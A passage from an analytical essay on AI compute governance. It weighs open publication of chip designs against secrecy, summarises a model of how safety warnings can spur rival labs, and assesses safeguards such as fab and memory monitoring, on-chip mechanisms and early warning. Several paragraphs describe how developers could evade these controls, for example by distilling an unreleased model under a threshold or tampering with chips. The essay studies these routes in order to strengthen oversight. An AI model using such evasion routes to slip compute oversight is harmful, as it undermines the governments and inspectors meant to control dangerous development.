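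Bostrom also observes that if everyone had the same algorithms, the lead would depend largely on computing power. If everyone had the same chip designs as well, it would depend on access to fabs. Governments would therefore lose little control when a design was published if only TSMC could make the chip, but a great deal if any fab could.

The harm from openness also depends on when it happens. Bostrom argues that sharing results early does little harm if they would have spread anyway before the most dangerous stage. This is probably true of most papers on chip architecture today. A government could leave them unrestricted and restrict only large, unexpected advances.

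### How an announcement can start a race

The most serious objection to openness is that rivals may respond to news of progress by speeding up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning proves only that the danger is real. But advanced projects are more likely to produce dangerous findings, so a rival also learns that the laboratory may be ahead. The rival speeds up if it thinks the probability of this is above

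*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*ₗ) ÷ (*v*ₕ − *v*ₗ)

Here *v*ₕ is what the rival gains by speeding up when the laboratory is advanced, *v*ₗ is what it gains when the laboratory is not, *c* is the cost of speeding up, and *h* is the extra risk now that the danger is confirmed. If *v*ₕ is 10, *v*ₗ is 2, *c* is 4 and *h* is 2, the rival speeds up when it thinks the laboratory is more than 50% likely to be advanced. If *h* were 4, the threshold would be 75%, so a warning of greater danger is less likely to start a race.

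Advanced laboratories lose most when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. Rivals therefore infer less progress from a voluntary warning. If public reports were compulsory, rivals would no longer have this reason to infer less progress. A report on a chip's performance would also disclose the progress instead of leaving rivals to infer it, so it might provoke them more than the warnings in Ding's model.

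A confidential channel could reduce this problem. Ding finds that each public warning is less likely to make the rival speed up when laboratories can also report to a narrower audience. In the model, laboratories whose only motive is to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone warn only when the benefit outweighs the harm from faster rivals, so voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident. Rewarding laboratories for reporting can undo this, because some will then report for the money.

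Recent events show how quickly companies react to each other. OpenAI says it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its programme for giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, though Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

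The first example also counts against secrecy. OpenAI reacted to a rumour, and rumours about a secret chip would spread too, through suppliers and engineers who change jobs. Secrecy might leave rivals racing against an exaggerated threat. But accurate news can also be harmful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and being behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. So a report that a rival had a chip ten times as efficient could make the losing side more reckless. A credible report that nobody had such a chip could calm both sides.

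This favours telling governments first and the public later, but governments are racing each other too. Without a treaty, the US might treat a confidential report from Nvidia as useful intelligence and keep it from China, which would create the kind of hidden advance that openness is supposed to prevent. The reporting rule would help most between states that had already agreed to limit AI development.

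### Safeguards that leave designs free to circulate

Governments could let engineers publish what they like and put the controls elsewhere. The table gives a judgement on whether four such controls would still work if chips became much better.

| Safeguard | Chips 10 times as efficient | Chips 100 times as efficient | Ordinary fabs can make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on total performance | Work | Clear on paper, but one chip can break them | Clear on paper, but nobody can count the chips |
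| Monitoring of fabs and HBM | Works, with less room for error | Works only if almost no chips go missing | Mostly fails |
| Mechanisms inside chips | Work if every new chip has them | Weaker, because an evader has fewer chips to tamper with | Fail for chips made in secret |
| Early warning from leading developers | Works, with less time to prepare | Leaves much less time | Works, but more actors catch up |

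A limit on total performance stays just as strict when chips improve. A single chip a hundred times as fast as an H100 would exceed the limit in the MIRI draft, but a manufacturer could still sell the public a version cut down to about a sixth of the full performance.

The rule would have to specify a numerical precision. By the ratings given earlier, a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s at 8-bit precision, but as 7.5 if each chip is compared at its lowest precision. Regulators would have to revise the rule as developers learned to train with fewer bits.

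Limits on training runs are easier to avoid than limits on hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a developer could train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the legal threshold. A developer can also fine-tune an existing model with less than 1% of the computation used to train it. A cap on the computing performance a group owns would limit all these activities, but inspectors would have to know what the group owned.

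Monitoring production is the most direct way to find out. In 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nanometres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced that year, so strict rules for them would barely affect the rest of the industry.

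Inspectors can also estimate chip numbers by counting memory stacks. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a million stacks are enough for at most 200,000 H100s. This check could still work after large gains in arithmetic efficiency if faster chips needed proportionally more memory bandwidth. It would fail for designs that keep their data on the chip, as NorthPole does.

Each missing chip matters more as chips become more efficient. Harack and colleagues note that the more of a country's known chips inspectors can account for, the less computing power the country could be hiding, provided there is no secret production. Suppose inspectors account for 99.9% of a million chips. If the missing thousand were H100s, they would be about 3% of the number needed for the run in the 10²⁶ FLOP example. If they were a hundred times as efficient as H100s, they would be enough for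 three such runs at once.

If ordinary fabs could make these chips, inspectors could easily miss the few wafers that a secret project needed. They might do better by checking masks, since a fab needs a new set for each design, but they would have to recognise an AI chip from its circuit pattern.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into a chip that report on or limit its use. O'Gara and colleagues describe several:

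- A meter could report how much computation a training run used without revealing the model or its data.
- Encrypted connections could show which chips were working together, and limit how many could do so.
- A trusted server could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.
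- A chip could need a fresh digital licence from time to time. In one proposal, a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1% of its normal performance.

These features don't need to take up much space. One design scatters 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

Better chips could help these mechanisms spread, because buyers would want to replace older chips sooner. If the total computing power of all chips sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold after the mechanisms arrived would provide 84% of that total within two years. A ban on new designs would leave the world with chips that mostly lack such features. But new chips can spread the mechanisms only if the mechanisms are ready when the efficient chip is, and none of the more ambitious mechanisms has a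 working prototype secure enough for a treaty.

Tampering becomes a bigger problem with very efficient chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a state could hardly alter thousands of chips one at a time. At one chip a day, a laboratory would need about 80 years to alter the 29,000 H100s in the example, but less than ten months to alter 290 chips that were a hundred times as efficient. Someone who made the chips in secret could leave the mechanism out, which would be easiest if the full layout were public. This is a reason to protect layouts even if architectural ideas circulate freely.

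Inspectors could start with the chips that already exist. Harack and colleagues propose installing simple verification devices in data centres and building a shared data centre that both sides have checked, for running tests without exposing secrets. They think this could work within a few years of serious effort, even if developers could train across many small sites and algorithms improved quickly. But the devices would cover only the data centres that inspectors knew about.

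Early warning, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to find the chips. Since the biggest investors in computing tend to encounter dangerous new capabilities first, Pilz and colleagues want them to test for these and share what they find so others can prepare. In the earlier example, a follower with a thousandth of the leader's budget took about five years to catch up, or a little over three after a sudden tenfold fall in the cost of computing. A hundredfold fall would leave only about twenty months to prepare.

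Twenty months is plenty of time to repair most known software flaws. Anthropic used its warning about Mythos to do this, restricting access to the model while it helped defenders fix the affected systems. But twenty months may be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Developers can also fail to notice a dangerous capability until after they release a model. And under a treaty that halted frontier training, nobody could lawfully reach a new capability first and warn the others, so the first sign of it might come from someone who had broken the treaty.
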